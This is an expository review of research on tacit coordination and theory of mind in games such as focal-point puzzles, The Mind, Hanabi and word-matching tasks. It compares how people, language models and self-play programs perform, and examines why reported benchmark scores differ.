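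The models in these tests date from early 2025 or before. Lupu and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026 with the same conclusions. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still cites the 2025 results as evidence of how language models perform in interactive theory-of-mind tests. GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B have since played Codenames in the MINDGAMES competition, but it did not include Decrypto, human partners or questions about what another player knows.

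## Can players coordinate when no message is allowed?

Players can often coordinate without a message if something in the situation points them to the same choice, or if they can learn from how long a partner waits. People and the best language models of 2026 can do both, and in a simplified version of The Mind, some of these models made fewer errors than people. There is less evidence that these models adapt to a partner during a game, and many smaller models confuse what they know with what their partner knows.

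### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City if the two had not agreed on a place or time and could not communicate. Each knew the other faced the same problem. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

The station is a focal point, an option that stands out to both players, so they can both choose it without communicating. Ann's own preferences matter little, because she and Ben are each trying to go where the other expects. Which option stands out also depends on who the players are. Schelling questioned people in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive at Grand Central, and visitors from elsewhere might have chosen another place.

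A prominent option helps players coordinate more if it is unique. When Schelling showed people a map with a single house and many crossroads, eleven chose the house and so met there, but the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one. The tenth lever in the lever game is a focal point for the same reason.

Schelling called his sample unscientific, but the effect was large. Of 42 people who tried to match a partner by naming heads or tails, 36 said heads. The chance that two of them, picked at random, gave the same answer is

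(36 · 35 + 6 · 5) / (42 · 41) ≈ 0.75,

compared with 0.5 for coin flips. Researchers call this number the coordination index.

### Do language models choose the same focal points as people?

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 language models multiple-choice questions that people had answered in earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main analysis pooled the answers of seven open models from 2024 and 2025. When the task was to match a partner, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but worse on the Nottingham ones.

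One Nottingham question offered a choice of champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. Most people chose money, and two people would match about 87 per cent of the time. The models often chose chocolate and would match about 54 per cent of the time. When the options were the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people who had to guess a partner's choice mostly picked 2000. Many models picked 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list.

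More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list. The first option was a poor focal point because the researchers had shuffled the options.

Aharon and colleagues also pooled this model's answers with people's. On the Nottingham matching questions, a pair drawn from the mixed pool was less likely to match than a pair of people, by about 17 percentage points for a question with five options. However, the standard prompt described the model's partner as another language model, so the model was not trying to match a person. Describing the partner as a person from Nottingham cut the gap by almost half.

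Focal points are less useful when players must choose different options. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model each choose once, without messages, after telling each copy that the other player was the same model. They scored the results from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for an equilibrium that players could reach without coordinating. Several small open models did well when both copies had to match, but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ, because identical reasoning led them to the same choice. Two newer models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored well above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. Because of the cost, Sinishaw and colleagues tested only the open models in larger games, in which two teams of two or three copies faced each other. Most of the open models scored below 0 in these games once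 each player had three options.

### Two ways to use time in The Mind

In The Mind, players gain information as they wait. Yang and colleagues used a two-player version with ten levels. Each player gets one card from a deck numbered 1 to 100 at level 1, two at level 2, and so on, for a total of 110 cards across all levels. Players see their own cards, the cards already on the table and how many cards their partner has left. Playing a card while the partner holds a lower one counts as an error. The partner's lower cards are then played automatically, and the game continues.

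The simplest strategy is to wait in proportion to the gap between your lowest card, a, and the last card played, c:

waiting time = τ · (a − c).

Here τ is the tempo, in seconds per number. At the start of a level, c is 0. With a tempo of 0.5, Ann waits 15 seconds to play a 30, and Ben waits 30 seconds to play a 60. Two players who follow this linear strategy exactly and share a tempo never make a mistake. But if Ben's tempo is 0.2, he plays the 60 after 12 seconds, before Ann has played her 30.

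The linear strategy also wastes information. If Ben held a 5, he would probably have played it within a few seconds, so every second of silence makes a low card less likely. A Bayesian player uses this silence as evidence. Let B be Ben's lowest card and T the time at which he plays it. After t seconds of silence, Ann's belief is

P(B = k | T > t) ∝ P(T > t | B = k) · P(B = k).

The last factor is the probability of card k before the wait. The other is the chance that Ben would still be waiting if he held k, which Yang and colleagues model as

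P(T > t | B = k) = exp(−[t / (τ · (k − c))]^γ).

With γ above 1, a player becomes more likely to act the longer they have waited. Yang and colleagues set γ to 2 and τ to 0.5. Five seconds into a level, the chance that Ben would still be waiting is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, if he holds a 10, but 97 per cent if he holds a 60.

Suppose Ann holds a 30 at level 1. Ben's card is equally likely to be any of the other 99, of which 29 are lower than hers and 70 are higher. Ann weights each card by the chance that Ben would still be waiting if he held it, then adds up the weights separately for the lower and higher cards.

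| Seconds of silence | Total weight of lower cards | Total weight of higher cards | Chance that Ben's card is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.0 | 70.0 | 71% |
| 5 | 15.1 | 67.8 | 82% |
| 7 | 11.1 | 65.7 | 86% |

The Bayesian player in the experiment plays once this chance reaches 85 per cent. Ann reaches that threshold after about 6.7 seconds, less than half the linear player's 15 seconds. She accepts a 15 per cent chance of an error by playing then, so a player who wants to finish quickly should expect some errors.

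### People and models with the same partners

Yang and colleagues paired every player with five kinds of rule-based partner. One was linear and one Bayesian, both with a fixed tempo. Two others used the same strategies but updated their tempo after each card, to 70 per cent of the old tempo plus 30 per cent of the rate of the latest play. For example, if the tempo was 0.5 and somebody waited 16 seconds to play a card 20 above the last, a rate of 0.8 seconds per number, the new tempo would be 0.59. The fifth decided at random each second whether to play.

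The researchers recruited 150 people, 30 for each kind of partner. They also tested three computer-use agents, which operate a program by looking at screenshots and clicking. These were versions of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers used text prompts to test ten language models, including the same three and several smaller open models. At each step of a simulated clock, the model received a description of the game and chose whether to wait or play.

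The strongest text models played at least as large a share of cards without error as people did, and some beat even the most efficient human games on both success and time. However, the text models' clock advanced only between prompts, so it left out the time they spent computing an answer. The computer-use agents are the fairer comparison of speed because they used the same screen and real clock as people. They matched people on success but took much longer.

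The text models' waiting times also changed, sometimes a great deal, when Yang and colleagues asked for a decision every half or quarter of a simulated second instead of every second. Some models seemed to respond to how many times they had already waited, regardless of how long each wait was. Larger models were less sensitive to the change, but the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra only with one-second steps.

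People and models generally got the best combination of success and speed with Bayesian partners. Yang and colleagues also checked which of several strategies best fitted each player's timing. A Bayesian strategy fitted best for most of the larger models, and for people when their partner was Bayesian or adjusted its tempo. A constant wait fitted people's timing better when they played with the random partner or the fixed linear one. A good fit to the Bayesian strategy does not mean that a player calculated probabilities. When asked about their strategy, 33 participants mentioned their partner's timing and 35 said they waited longer with higher cards, while many others gave no usable answer.

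### Did players adapt to their partners?

Yang and colleagues compared error rates in the first and last thirds of each player's 55 cards to see who improved during a game. The table covers games with the two partners that adjusted their tempo.

| Player | Partner | Errors in first third | Errors in last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Linear | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| People | Bayesian | 14.6% | 10.7% |
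| GPT-6 Astra | Linear | 9.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Bayesian | 10.0% | 7.2% |

Both human improvements are statistically significant. The error rates of people's partners changed by less than 1.5 points, so the partners' adjustments probably don't explain the improvements. Yang and colleagues conclude that people adapted and that GPT-6 Astra adapted only to a limited extent.

The evidence for that contrast comes mostly from the linear partner. With the Bayesian partner, people cut their errors by 27 per cent and GPT-6 Astra by 28 per cent. The model played only ten games with each partner, so its fall of 2.8 points is about five errors and could be chance. It also started with fewer errors than people made at the end, so it had less room to improve.

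Its prompts were another handicap because they showed only the five most recent plays, while a person could remember how the partner had behaved since the first level. This can't be the whole explanation, since the computer-use agents showed no reliable improvement in both speed and success either. Part of any change between the first and last thirds of a game may also come from the different deals, since the first third starts with one card per player and the last third has nine or ten.

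Yang and colleagues paired people with a rule-based partner rather than with each other, which made it possible to tell who was adapting to whom. The results therefore don't show how well two people would coordinate, or whether two models would do better.

### Keeping track of what a partner knows

In The Mind, both players know which information is hidden from whom. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) varies this knowledge from game to game, so the best choice depends on what each player knows about the other. Two copies of a language model each get a profession and the same four words, in random order. They win if they choose the same word without communicating.

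In one scenario, player 1 is a tailor and player 2 is a surgeon. Of the four words, "fabric" suits only the tailor, "scalpel" suits only the surgeon, "stitches" suits both, and "bicycle" suits neither. The prompt tells both players who knows whose profession.

| Condition | What the players know | Expected choice |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | "Stitches", which suits both |
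| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | "Scalpel", the surgeon's word |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | "Bicycle", which depends on neither profession |

In the asymmetric condition, the surgeon can't know that "fabric" or "stitches" would mean anything special to the partner. The tailor has to realise this and choose the surgeon's word. Schelling gave people a similar problem, asking them to imagine that they and a partner had parachuted into an area and needed to meet. Only one of them knew where the other had landed, and both knew this. Nearly all the players who knew their partner's location walked the whole way, while most of the others stayed where they were.

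Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, eight of Google's open Gemma models, and one model each from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Each model played 90 games, covering ten scenarios in all three conditions with each of three prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third told it to consider what each player knew about the other.

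Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice in nearly every symmetric and asymmetric game, regardless of the prompt. In the zero-knowledge condition, it did poorly unless prompted to think about the partner's knowledge.

Most other models did much worse. Both players chose the expected word in fewer than half of the symmetric games and in about 20 to 30 per cent of the asymmetric ones. Two players choosing at random would both pick it about 6 per cent of the time. With zero knowledge, most models succeeded in 10 to 30 per cent of games when the prompt mentioned the partner's knowledge, and almost always failed otherwise. Asking models to reason tended to reduce matches on words other than the expected one, but it reliably improved coordination only for the most capable models.

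### What went wrong in the models' reasoning

Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the written reasoning from failed games. It looked for three groups of errors:

- errors about identity or meaning, such as inventing a profession or a far-fetched link between words;
- errors about knowledge, such as assuming that the partner knows something the prompt says is hidden;
- errors of strategy, such as trying to be original, or treating a word linked to one's own profession as obvious to everyone.

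In the asymmetric condition, models most often failed by misjudging or ignoring what their partner knew. One model, playing the tailor, wrote that the surgeon knew it was a tailor, although the prompt said the surgeon did not, and chose "fabric". Most failures in this condition came from the player who knew more. Models in the Decrypto perspective-taking test made a similar error, describing the eavesdropper as if she could see the keywords.

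With zero knowledge, models most often chose the word for their own profession, and when they did, they usually also misjudged what the partner knew. In the symmetric condition, they more often made odd associations or invented extra goals. Some models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose badly, so tracking knowledge was not the only difficulty.

The expected answers are open to question. For problems like these, Schelling wrote, "any solution is 'correct' if enough people think so". Two players who know nothing about each other might reasonably both choose "stitches", which has links to both "fabric" and "scalpel", instead of "bicycle", the odd one out. Rocca and colleagues counted such matches separately, as accidental. The objection doesn't apply to the many zero-knowledge games in which the players failed to match at all because at least one chose the word for its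 own profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead is also less certain than its scores suggest. The model wrote the scenarios, so it may have found their word associations unusually easy to recognise. It was also the only frontier model tested. Each model played only ten games for each combination of condition and prompt, always with a copy of itself, and two of the ten scenarios are nearly identical. People have not yet played the game, so nobody knows how often two people would choose "bicycle".

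## What do human teams do that many AI players do not?

Practised human Hanabi players agree in advance on what a hint means beyond its literal content, and even pairs who have seldom met can use these conventions. When people are allowed to talk freely, they also invent short names for things as they go, which language models have rarely done without special prompting or training. These habits don't guarantee a higher score, since the best Hanabi programs, when playing with copies of themselves, outscore the average of every human sample described below.

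### How well do people score at Hanabi?

Published averages for experienced players range from about 18 to 23 points out of 25, and much of the variation comes from how researchers treat lost games. The table compares sets of two-player games from the site hanab.live.

| Games | How researchers chose them | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent games | Latest games in February 2026, without unfinished games or known bots; lost games count as 0 | 425 | 18.5 |
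| The same games | Lost games keep their points | 425 | 20.3 |
| Full dataset behind the human proxies | No game with a score of 0 | 101,096 | 23.09 |
| Published part of that dataset | No game below 13 | 1,858 | 23.37 |

The recent games come from Fukushima and colleagues, who downloaded the 1,500 latest two-player games on the site, regardless of who played them or how they ended. They dropped 25 games that their software couldn't replay, 420 that stopped before a normal end, and the games or moves of accounts that looked like bots. Teams may abandon a game that is going badly, so even this sample may make the players look slightly better than they are.

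The larger dataset, which Dizdarević and colleagues collected, has no scores of 0, so it appears to leave out lost games. Such games are common. In the February sample, including games with bots, 292 of the 1,055 completed games ended with a third lost life. The published games average 0.28 points more than the full dataset, too large a difference for a random sample of this size.

Leaving out the bad games could raise the average from 18.5 to as much as 23.3, close to the published 23.4. Of the 425 recent games, 338 reached at least 13 points. If the other 87 all scored 0, the 338 averaged 18.52 × 425 / 338, or about 23.3. If some of the 87 scored more, the average of the 338 was lower.

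The scoring rule also affects comparisons with language models. The best models in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* averaged about 15 to 18 points under a rule that let teams keep their points after losing. The human figure under that rule is 20.3, so the gap is smaller than a comparison with 23.4 suggests. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and they played different deals from the human teams.

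None of these samples separates out beginners. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* puts experienced players at about 18 to 23 points and also uses 80,699 results logged on the website BoardGameGeek. That group is broader than the regulars of hanab.live, but people who log their games are probably keener than most players and may be more inclined to record a good result. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, describes casual play at a summer mathematics camp. The players had little strategy beyond playing from left to right, treating a hint as an instruction to play every card it pointed out, and using some form of the finesse.

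Scores for experts with AI partners don't show how well human teams play, because they also depend on the program. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), expert players played up to 20 games, alternating between two programs, and earned 60 US cents per point. According to the paper, the choice of human testers greatly affects such results.

### What the H-Group conventions add to a hint

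Many hanab.live players follow the conventions of a community called the H-Group. Players keep their newest card on the left and normally discard the oldest card that no hint has pointed out, which they call the chop. H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* includes these basic rules:

- Every hint is about one card in particular, the focus. If the hint points out the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the leftmost card that had no hint before.
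- A hint normally means either "play this card" or "save this card". It can mean "save" only if the focus is the chop, and only for a 5, a 2 whose other copy nobody can see, or the last copy of a card the team still needs. Players must use the rank to save a 5 or such a 2.
- Any other cards that the hint points out will be useful later.

Suppose the red stack has reached 2 and Ben can see no other red cards in Ann's hand or among the discards. No hint has yet pointed to any of his five cards. Ann now tells him which of his cards are red.

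| Ben's card, newest first | Literal content of the hint | What the conventions add |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 4 | Not red | Nothing |
| Red 3 | Red | It is the red 3, so play it |
| White 1 | Not red | Nothing |
| Red 5 | Red | It is the red 4 or 5, so keep it |
| Green 1 | Not red | Nothing; it remains the next card to discard |

Ben's second card could be any of eight red cards if he takes the hint literally: two 1s, one 2, two 3s, two 4s or the 5. Only a 3 can be played now, so playing the card would succeed one time in four. But the hint doesn't include his chop, so its focus is the leftmost red card and it must mean "play", which makes that card the red 3. The other red card must be useful later, so it is a 4 or the 5. Ann has used one token to tell Ben which card to play now and which to keep.

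The same word would mean something else if Ben's cards were in a different order. Suppose a red 4 is in the discard pile and the hint points out his oldest card. That card could be a red 3 to play or the last red 4 to save, so Ben can't safely play it until he learns more.

Ann can even use a hint to get Ben to play a card that the hint does not describe. Suppose the red stack is at 1, Ben knows that one of his cards is a 3, and Ann tells him it is red. Under the H-Group's rules, she is promising that the red 3 can be played and that the team holds any card that must be played before it. Ben first looks for the red 2 among the cards he has had hints about. If none fits, he assumes the red 2 is the leftmost card he has had no hints about, and plays that. This is the two-player form of the finesse.

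Other communities have their own versions of these conventions. On the gaming site Board Game Arena, players who use the finesse also treat the oldest unmarked card as safe to discard, but the person who opens a table chooses its conventions. According to the guide, visitors should respect that choice.

### How much do the conventions convey?

Fukushima and colleagues calculated that 31.4 per cent of the plays in the 425 human games should have failed if hints carried only their literal content, but only 5.3 per cent did. They call the difference, about 26 percentage points, the convention gap. They used the same calculation for people's games with hand-written programs.

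The prediction already includes careful card counting, so counting can't explain the difference. The players also did better than a perfect card counter, who would have played the card with the lowest literal risk and failed 15.6 per cent of the time on the same turns. People often passed over that card for one that looked riskier but was in fact safer. This doesn't prove that both players shared a rule, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a difference, and the game records can't rule out help from chat.

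*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* compares these games with five levels of off-belief agents. Even level 5, which infers the most from hints, has a gap of 21.7 points, smaller than that of people. People and level 5 both rely heavily on one simple convention, playing a card as soon as the partner names its colour. In that situation the gap is about 40 points for both.

The clearest difference is in finesses. People played a card they had no hint about straight after a colour hint about another card 193 times. If the hints were taken literally, 69.6 per cent of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7 per cent did. Level 5 hardly ever makes such a play, and when it does, its success rate is little better than the literal prediction. The paper suggests that off-belief learning may be unable to express such a hint, because each level interprets past actions in a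 fixed way. Programs trained to imitate human games also lost this convention, though they kept the common ones, so a test that uses such programs in place of people may miss it.

A pair can score very highly with almost no finesses, as Level 5 did when its partner was a copy of itself. It averaged 24.16 points, compared with 18.5 for the human games, and only 2.4 per cent of its plays failed.

### How partners shorten their descriptions

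Hanabi players can publish a list of conventions before they sit down. Psychologists use repeated reference games to study how people create new ones. In these games, partners identify the same unfamiliar objects again and again. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) ran the classic experiment in *Referring as a Collaborative Process*. Two students who couldn't see each other had identical sets of 12 abstract figures made from tangram pieces. The director described the figures in a set order so that the other student could arrange a matching row. They could talk as much as they liked, and they did the task six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

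Directors used an average of about 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. One first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front, and by the end said only "the ice skater". The short name works because the partner has already accepted it for this figure. The partner helps create it by asking questions, offering a different description or agreeing to the current one. Hint tokens rule out most of this in Hanabi, where a player can't ask what a hint meant.

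Larger experiments have found the same pattern and shown that people adapt most when they can tell whether a particular listener has understood. Boyce, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Structure Constrains the Emergence of Conventions in Group Communication*, ran 313 online games with 1,319 people. A director described abstract figures to between one and five listeners, and the researchers varied how much the listeners could say in reply. Descriptions became shorter and choices more accurate across these conditions, but small groups that could talk freely settled more strongly on names of their own than large groups with little feedback.

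### Do language models shorten theirs?

In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) studied this question using five models that accept both text and pictures, including GPT-4. A speaker and a listener saw the same small set of pictures, and the speaker had to identify each picture to the listener several times. The models could play either role.

GPT-4 could follow a partner whose descriptions grew shorter, but when the models were speakers, they did not shorten their own descriptions unprompted, and only some did so even when strongly prompted. Shortening in response to such a prompt also doesn't show that a model is tracking what its current partner has understood.

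Further training can help language models form conventions. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) trained models on examples of convention formation, which they selected with simple rules. The models became significantly better at forming conventions, both in a reference game where people reliably form them and in a task based on ordinary documents. The earlier failure is therefore at least partly a result of how developers had trained models. Ordinary training rewards full, self-contained answers, which may be the opposite of what a familiar partner needs.

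In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models could manage the whole exchange with a person. They gave 89 pairs, with a person or a model in each role, four rounds with pictures of objects that have no obvious names. This design is more demanding than replaying human descriptions to a model, because each partner's next message depends on what the other has just said. The researchers concluded that the models could not produce and interpret descriptions interactively well enough for smooth communication.

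All three experiments predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models released in the second half of 2026, so they don't show whether the newest models shorten, reuse and adapt their descriptions without special training.

### What explains the human lead?

Conventions learned in advance best explain how well hanab.live players understand each other. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* grouped pairs by how often they had played together in the sample. The convention gap was 23.6 points for pairs with one game together and 26.6 for pairs with five or more. It was still about 22 points for pairs with one game together whose players each had at most two games in the sample. Most of the understanding was therefore present from the start, although some of these pairs may have played together before the nine days the sample covers.

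Knowing the conventions isn't enough, however. DeepSeek-R1 lost at least half of its two-player games with the human proxies even when its prompt explained the H-Group conventions. A player also has to notice which convention applies, keep track of which cards have had hints, and work out which exception the partner has in mind. Learning conventions in advance also can't explain human performance in the reference games, where nobody had names for the figures beforehand.

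Copies of a self-play program always have an agreement in advance, so this is not unique to people either. Sokota and colleagues' Ataraxos averages 24.45 points with two players even before it searches during the game, which is more than the human sample averages with lost games excluded. The hanab.live players, however, have spread one system across a community, so a player can use it with a partner who learned it separately and plays at a different level.

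A common cultural background matters more when the signals are words or familiar objects. For example, most people in Nottingham chose money from a list of prizes, while many language models chose chocolate. Shared experience may also help human pairs in Decrypto. However, the models had learned from human writing too, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made only slightly more wrong guesses than the people.

Players' backgrounds explain little about Hanabi's conventions. A player can't learn from everyday life that a hint is about the leftmost new card, and experienced players at different tables follow different rules. In reference games, a player's background can suggest a first description, such as a skater, but people from similar backgrounds still end up with different names in different groups. Partners therefore have to settle on conventions and names through their interactions with each other.

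The most direct evidence of a human lead over language models is in adapting to a particular partner. In The Mind, Yang and colleagues found that people's success rose over the course of the game with all five kinds of partner, although the rise was not statistically reliable with every kind. No model improved as consistently. But the best models still did as well as people, so a player with a good general strategy may not need to adapt much to win.

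People don't always adapt successfully, either. In the 2017 experiment with three hand-written Hanabi programs, people sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed out. These plays failed 84.3 per cent of the time, more than the 72.2 per cent expected from the literal information. In the hanab.live games, the same kind of play failed only 22.3 per cent of the time. The site's regulars are more practised, but the contrast suggests that playing an unhinted card works only with a partner who has given a reason to play it.

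## What does a score in these games measure?

A score in these games measures how well a particular team did under a particular set of rules, and it can change greatly with the partner, the prompt or the scoring rule. In published tests of two-player Hanabi, DeepSeek-R1's average score has ranged from 5.4 to 14.2 points. A high score doesn't prove that a player has theory of mind, because a team can win with a code it agreed on beforehand. Testing with unfamiliar partners rules out private codes, but some players still do well in these tests by following fixed rules.

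### Six test designs

| Test | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | The policy works when every player follows it | Whether anyone else could play with it |
| Cross-play | Separately trained or different agents can play together | Whether people, or agents trained by other methods, could join them |
| Live people | These people could play with the agent in the time they had | Whether other people could, whether they liked it, and which partner did the adapting |
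| Human proxies | The agent fits the habits of the people whose games trained the proxies | How it would do with beginners, or with people who learn or lose trust |
| Rule-based partners | The agent can play with a partner whose behaviour researchers know exactly | Whether it could play with a partner that follows other rules or none |
| Replayed games | The agent understands hints that people really gave | How the person giving hints would have responded to its mistakes |

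An agent's score can depend heavily on the partners it is tested with. Agents trained with off-belief learning have averaged more than 23 points with one another and 21.04 with human proxies, but only 3.80 with unfamiliar partners trained by ordinary self-play.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 has four different scores

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on planning problems, board games, Hanabi and the negotiation game Diplomacy. Nine of the models played Hanabi, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.0 points in the two-player game. Ramesh and colleagues point out in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* that the same model averaged 14.2 in their test. Dizdarević and colleagues report two more averages, both with human proxies.

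| Test | Partner | Prompt | Games | Score after losing all lives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN-Bench | Copy of itself | Lists what each card could be | Not stated | Probably the points so far | 6.0 |
| Ramesh and colleagues | Copy of itself | Simple | 10 | The points so far | 14.2 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Human proxy | Describes the game | 100 | 0 | 5.43 |
| Dizdarević and colleagues | Human proxy | Also explains the H-Group conventions | 100 | 0 | 9.91 |

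The type of partner can't explain the gap between 6.0 and 14.2, because both tests used self-play. The prompt probably doesn't explain it either. When Ramesh and colleagues tried several prompts on Grok-3-mini, the SPIN-Bench prompt did better than their minimal one, though that test used a different model and only one five-player deal.

The number of games is a more likely cause. Yao and colleagues don't state this number, but it can be partly inferred from their averages. Hanabi scores are whole numbers, so an average over five games must be a multiple of 0.2. All 32 averages for the other eight models are multiples of 0.2. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 6.0, 16.0, 11.3 and 13.0 with two, three, four and five players. The 11.3 is not a multiple of 0.2, but it fits a total of 34 points over three games. If DeepSeek-R1 played only three games with two players, scores of 2, 2 and 14 would average 6.

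Invalid replies may also have played a part. In SPIN-Bench, a model that keeps proposing illegal moves after ten retries loses automatically. Ramesh and colleagues found that DeepSeek models sometimes answered in the wrong format, and they advise repeating the request or resuming the game when this happens. Neither paper reports how often DeepSeek-R1's replies failed in SPIN-Bench.

The scoring rule for lost games is also uncertain. Ramesh and colleagues say that SPIN-Bench lets teams keep their points after a loss, but Yao and colleagues write only that they use the final score when the game ends. If lost games counted as zero, two losses and one score of 18 would also average 6.

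With the human proxies, the partner and the scoring rule both differed. DeepSeek-R1's median score was 0, so at least half of its games were losses. The version with the conventions averaged 9.91 overall, so its remaining games must have averaged about 20 points or more, close to the 22.76 that the proxies average when they play together. This version therefore tended either to play well or to score 0.

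The team would have needed 4.29 more points per game on average to match the 14.2 from self-play. It lost between 50 and 60 per cent of its games. If it had lost more than that, even perfect scores in the rest could not have produced the reported average. Letting the team keep its points from lost games would therefore close the gap if it had between about 7 and 9 points when it lost. This is plausible, so the scoring rule alone could account for the difference.

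For the version without the conventions, the same calculation shows that the scoring rule could explain the whole gap only if lost games had reached at least 11 points on average, and possibly more than 17. That is less likely, so the partner or the prompt probably mattered too. To separate these causes, researchers would have to test DeepSeek-R1 with both kinds of partner, using the same prompt, deals and scoring rule.

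### Can a team win without theory of mind?

In five-player Hanabi, a program that plays by simple arithmetic, using the hat-guessing code, averages 24.89 points without modeling what a partner believes or intends. Self-play programs can also learn that a red hint means "play your newest card" without representing why a partner would give it. In principle, any policy could be a table that lists an action for every history, so the score alone doesn't show how a player chose its moves.

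People who write such a code have to think about what each player can see, but they do this before the game, so their reasoning is not evidence that the program can do the same. A trained network might still represent what its partner knows, but researchers would need a method other than scoring to detect this.

Supporters of these games as tests of theory of mind can reply that a code is useless with an unfamiliar partner, who has not agreed to it, so the player has to work out what the partner knows and means. SAD's average score fell from 23.97 points in self-play to 2.52 in cross-play, which supports the first claim, about codes.

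A high score with a new partner doesn't necessarily show that a player has learned about that partner. Agents trained with a large entropy bonus average 24.45 points with partners from separate runs because their training leads them to nearly the same policy. Off-belief agents do well with human proxies they did not train with, although they interpret every partner's past actions by the same fixed assumption. Two people who have studied the H-Group conventions can also understand each other in their first game without learning much about one another.

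A more demanding test changes what the partner knows and checks whether the player changes its choice. Rocca and colleagues did this in their word-matching game. Word associations are enough when both players know each other's professions, but a player has to switch to the partner's word when the partner doesn't know the player's profession.

The models' written reasoning fits this account. Rocca and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the reasoning behind successful matches into levels ranging from simple word association to reasoning about what the partner thinks the player knows. When at least one player lacked information, successful players that were asked to think step by step mostly reasoned about the partner's knowledge. When both players knew everything, some, especially the weaker models, matched without considering the partner's knowledge. However, models don't always write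 down what determined their choice, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the players it was judging.

A player could pass even this test with a simple rule, "if your partner doesn't know your profession, choose the word for theirs", but applying the rule requires keeping track of what the partner knows, which is a basic form of theory of mind. The test is better evidence of theory of mind than a high Hanabi score, though ten short scenarios can't show that a model would do the same in a long game.

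### Other things that affect the score

A player who understands a hint can still lose by forgetting it. When Ramesh and colleagues made models keep their own notes, scores fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points. In this setup, three of the four models did worse with two players than with three or four, which the researchers attribute mainly to poor tracking of the cards. If a table shows only final scores, readers could mistake these tracking errors for poor cooperation.

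The required answer format can have a similar effect. Ramesh and colleagues asked models to rate every legal move and then choose one, and the models sometimes chose a move they had rated lower than another. GPT-4o occasionally named illegal moves. Researchers also have to decide how to handle illegal moves. A model that can try again may lose nothing, while in the MINDGAMES competition a single illegal clue lost the whole game of Codenames.

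Language models may also have read advice about Hanabi during training. The minimal prompt in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, which leaves out strategy, partly tests this knowledge. Mistral Medium 3 usually lost early with this prompt and improved considerably with more guidance, which Ramesh and colleagues interpret as a lack of knowledge about the game. A model that has read more about Hanabi could therefore outscore one that reasons equally well. Dizdarević and colleagues suggest extending their challenge to variants of Hanabi, such as those with rainbow cards, which would also make it harder to rely on memorised advice for the standard version.

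In larger teams, strong players can keep the score high even when a teammate is weak. The clone in the human-proxy experiments averaged 7.19 points with two copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies. Three of these proxies together averaged 21.21, so replacing one with the clone lowered the average by only about 2 points.

Strong partners did not bring every weak player to a high score. An agent that started from the same clone, but trained without the penalty for moving away from human play, averaged 3.99 points with copies of itself and only 6.93 with two proxies. A weak player therefore seems to benefit from strong partners only if it shares their conventions. The challenge's three-player scores also average games in which the tested agent fills one seat with games in which it fills two, so they don't show how much the proxies contributed.

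### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

In 2024, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do, for example by answering a question about it, while functional theory of mind is the ability to act well in response to that agent. A player who correctly said that a partner would misread a hint, but gave the hint anyway, would show the literal kind without the functional kind.

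An agent's score in play may not match its skill at predicting people's moves. In the two-player human-proxy challenge, the ordinary entry that best predicted people's moves had the lowest score in play, and the entry that came second in play predicted them poorly.

Ramesh and colleagues also tried giving a Hanabi player several advisers, all copies of one language model. One adviser was meant to infer teammates' intentions from their past moves. In two-player games its speculation made the results erratic, with one score of 23 and a few below 10, so the researchers removed that adviser. Extra statements about a partner's intentions can therefore be worse than none if the player can't tell which to trust.

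Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues compared prediction and action directly in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026). They gave a model goals such as making one character, Liam, believe that another, Ava, is in the break room, or making him believe this when she is somewhere else. The model could move objects and send characters in or out of rooms but could not talk to them. To create a false belief, it might let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him away and then move her.

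Each task also had a question-and-answer version. The model read a story in which somebody had already achieved the goals, then answered questions about where everything was and what each character believed. It passed only if every answer was correct. Slater and colleagues tested six models on 600 tasks, made from 120 sets of goals in five settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. Forty people each did the acting version of 15 tasks.

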